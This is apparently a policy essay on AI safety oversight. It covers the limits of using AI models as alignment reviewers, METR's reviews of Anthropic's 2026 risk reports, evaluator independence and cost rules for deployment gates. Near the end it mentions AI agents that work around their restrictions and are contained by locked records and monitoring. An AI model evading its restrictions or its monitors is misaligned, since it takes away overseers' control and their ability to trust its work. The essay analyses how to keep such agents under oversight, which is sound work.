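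A reader raises a serious objection in a comment under the post. Human science can correct its errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Every part of research also involves judgement, such as deciding what to plot and which odd result to pursue, so nobody can check each judgement separately. And as models go beyond what people can do, human examples will guide their judgement less.

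Adding AI reviewers helps less when they share the same errors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a given flaw in a safety study 20% of the time. If three reviewers err independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that for 10% of flaws, every copy of the model has the same blind spot, and that the rest of its errors are independent. Three copies will then all miss a flaw about 10% of the time, and so will a thousand copies. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which protects against chance errors but not against a shared blind spot.

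Researchers could test AI reviewers by planting errors in studies and counting how many the reviewers find. They could also use models from several developers, although these learn from much of the same text and so may miss the same errors. Leike's argument works best where researchers can measure success, for example by how often an automated attacker gets past a safeguard. It works less well for an argument that a new kind of system is safe, because there is no similar way to measure whether that argument is right.

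Faster research may not help with timing either. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with other capabilities. Suppose researchers without AI would need four years to build a dangerous system and five years to learn how to align it. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, the system arrives in about five months and the solution in six. The unprotected period shrinks from a year to about five weeks, but people also have far less time to notice a mistake. If AI makes alignment research only five times faster, the solution takes a year, leaving about seven months unprotected. A plan that relies on faster research therefore needs alignment research to speed up more than capability research, or developers to hold capability research back.

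A developer can use automated researchers without relying on them completely. It can give them work whose results can be measured, keep people working on the rest, and refuse to approve a model's successor on the basis of the model's own safety assessment. If the models do badly on tests with planted errors, the fallback is to slow the development of more capable systems. That would be expensive, and a developer may find it very hard to do if it hasn't decided in advance who can order the slowdown and on what evidence.

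### Who decides that a gate is met

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

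An official who saw only the word "low" would miss most of this, including that the main reason the risk is low will weaken as models improve. Someone who forecast low risk for 2026 would have been right but would have learned little about whether the safeguards worked.

The review also had limits. METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But when a developer can block a review, readers can't know whether harsher ones exist. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced better terms, under which six METR staff have access similar to that of employees, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

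More access can change what reviewers find. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer's interests can affect its judgement of whether its models have reached a threshold, even when it is trying to be honest.

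Neither review obliged Anthropic to do anything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki argues that safety commitments like OpenAI's and Anthropic's should become mandatory, and that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies should enforce them. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

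The official can set better terms than METR had in October. The agency pays the evaluator, who has access to the logs and reports to the official and the developer on the same day. The developer can correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets, but can't delay the report. The contract states what happens if the system fails the test. The official should not be the only person who can approve going ahead, because an official who has promised savings from automation also has an interest in the result.

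### The cost of too much doubt

An official can also lose a lot by discounting a good forecast too heavily. The table uses the fallback rule with a loss of $100 million and compares two mistakes: treating a likely fix as if it had a 21% chance, and treating a fix with a 21% chance as if it were likely. "Likely" means a 95% chance for the cheap fallback and an 80% chance for the expensive one.

| Cost of fallback | Average cost of too much doubt | Average cost of too much trust |
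|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5 million | $69 million |
| $70 million | $50 million | $9 million |

For example, the doubtful official who buys the expensive fallback spends $70 million to avoid an average loss of $20 million, wasting $50 million. An official who is unsure how much to discount the forecast should therefore lean towards doubt when the fallback is cheap and towards trust when it is expensive, unless the loss would be irreversible.

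The cost of a fallback includes more than its budget. Suppose the agents could cut the wait for a benefit decision from eight weeks to one. Every month that the gate stays closed, people who qualify for help wait seven weeks longer for money they need for rent and food. Incident reports won't include their losses. If the official counts them, a fallback with a budget of $10 million might cost $70 million, which moves the line from 90% to 30%.

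When the possible loss is very large, the rule recommends more precautions than any agency can pay for. If *L* is $40 billion, a $40 million fallback is worth buying unless the chance of a fix is above 99.9%, and many other precautions would also qualify. The official then has to rank them by how much expected loss each one prevents per dollar, because money spent on a fallback for a problem that developers will probably fix is no longer available for a danger that nobody has promised to fix.

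Pausing also carries the risk Anthropic warns about, that a careful developer may lose its customers to a less careful one and leave the public less safe than before. But any developer can make this argument about any other, and if they all accept it, no gate will ever stay closed. Planners can ask for evidence, such as how many months behind the rival is and whether it lacks the safeguard. A developer with a six-month lead could pause for several weeks and keep most of that lead. The agency can avoid the problem in its own purchasing by applying the same test to every supplier, including those that make no forecasts.

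California may have set too strict a gate for nuclear power. In 1976 it banned new plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently, and nobody has started building a power reactor there since. The law may not have made much difference, because American utilities ordered very few reactors anywhere after the 1970s. Still, it required a permanent solution, and casks have kept the fuel safe for decades without one. The official could make the same mistake by refusing to use the agents until they stop working around their restrictions altogether. If locked records and a monitoring team keep harmful workarounds below the agency's threshold, the agency can safely use the agents while the developer is still looking for a fix.
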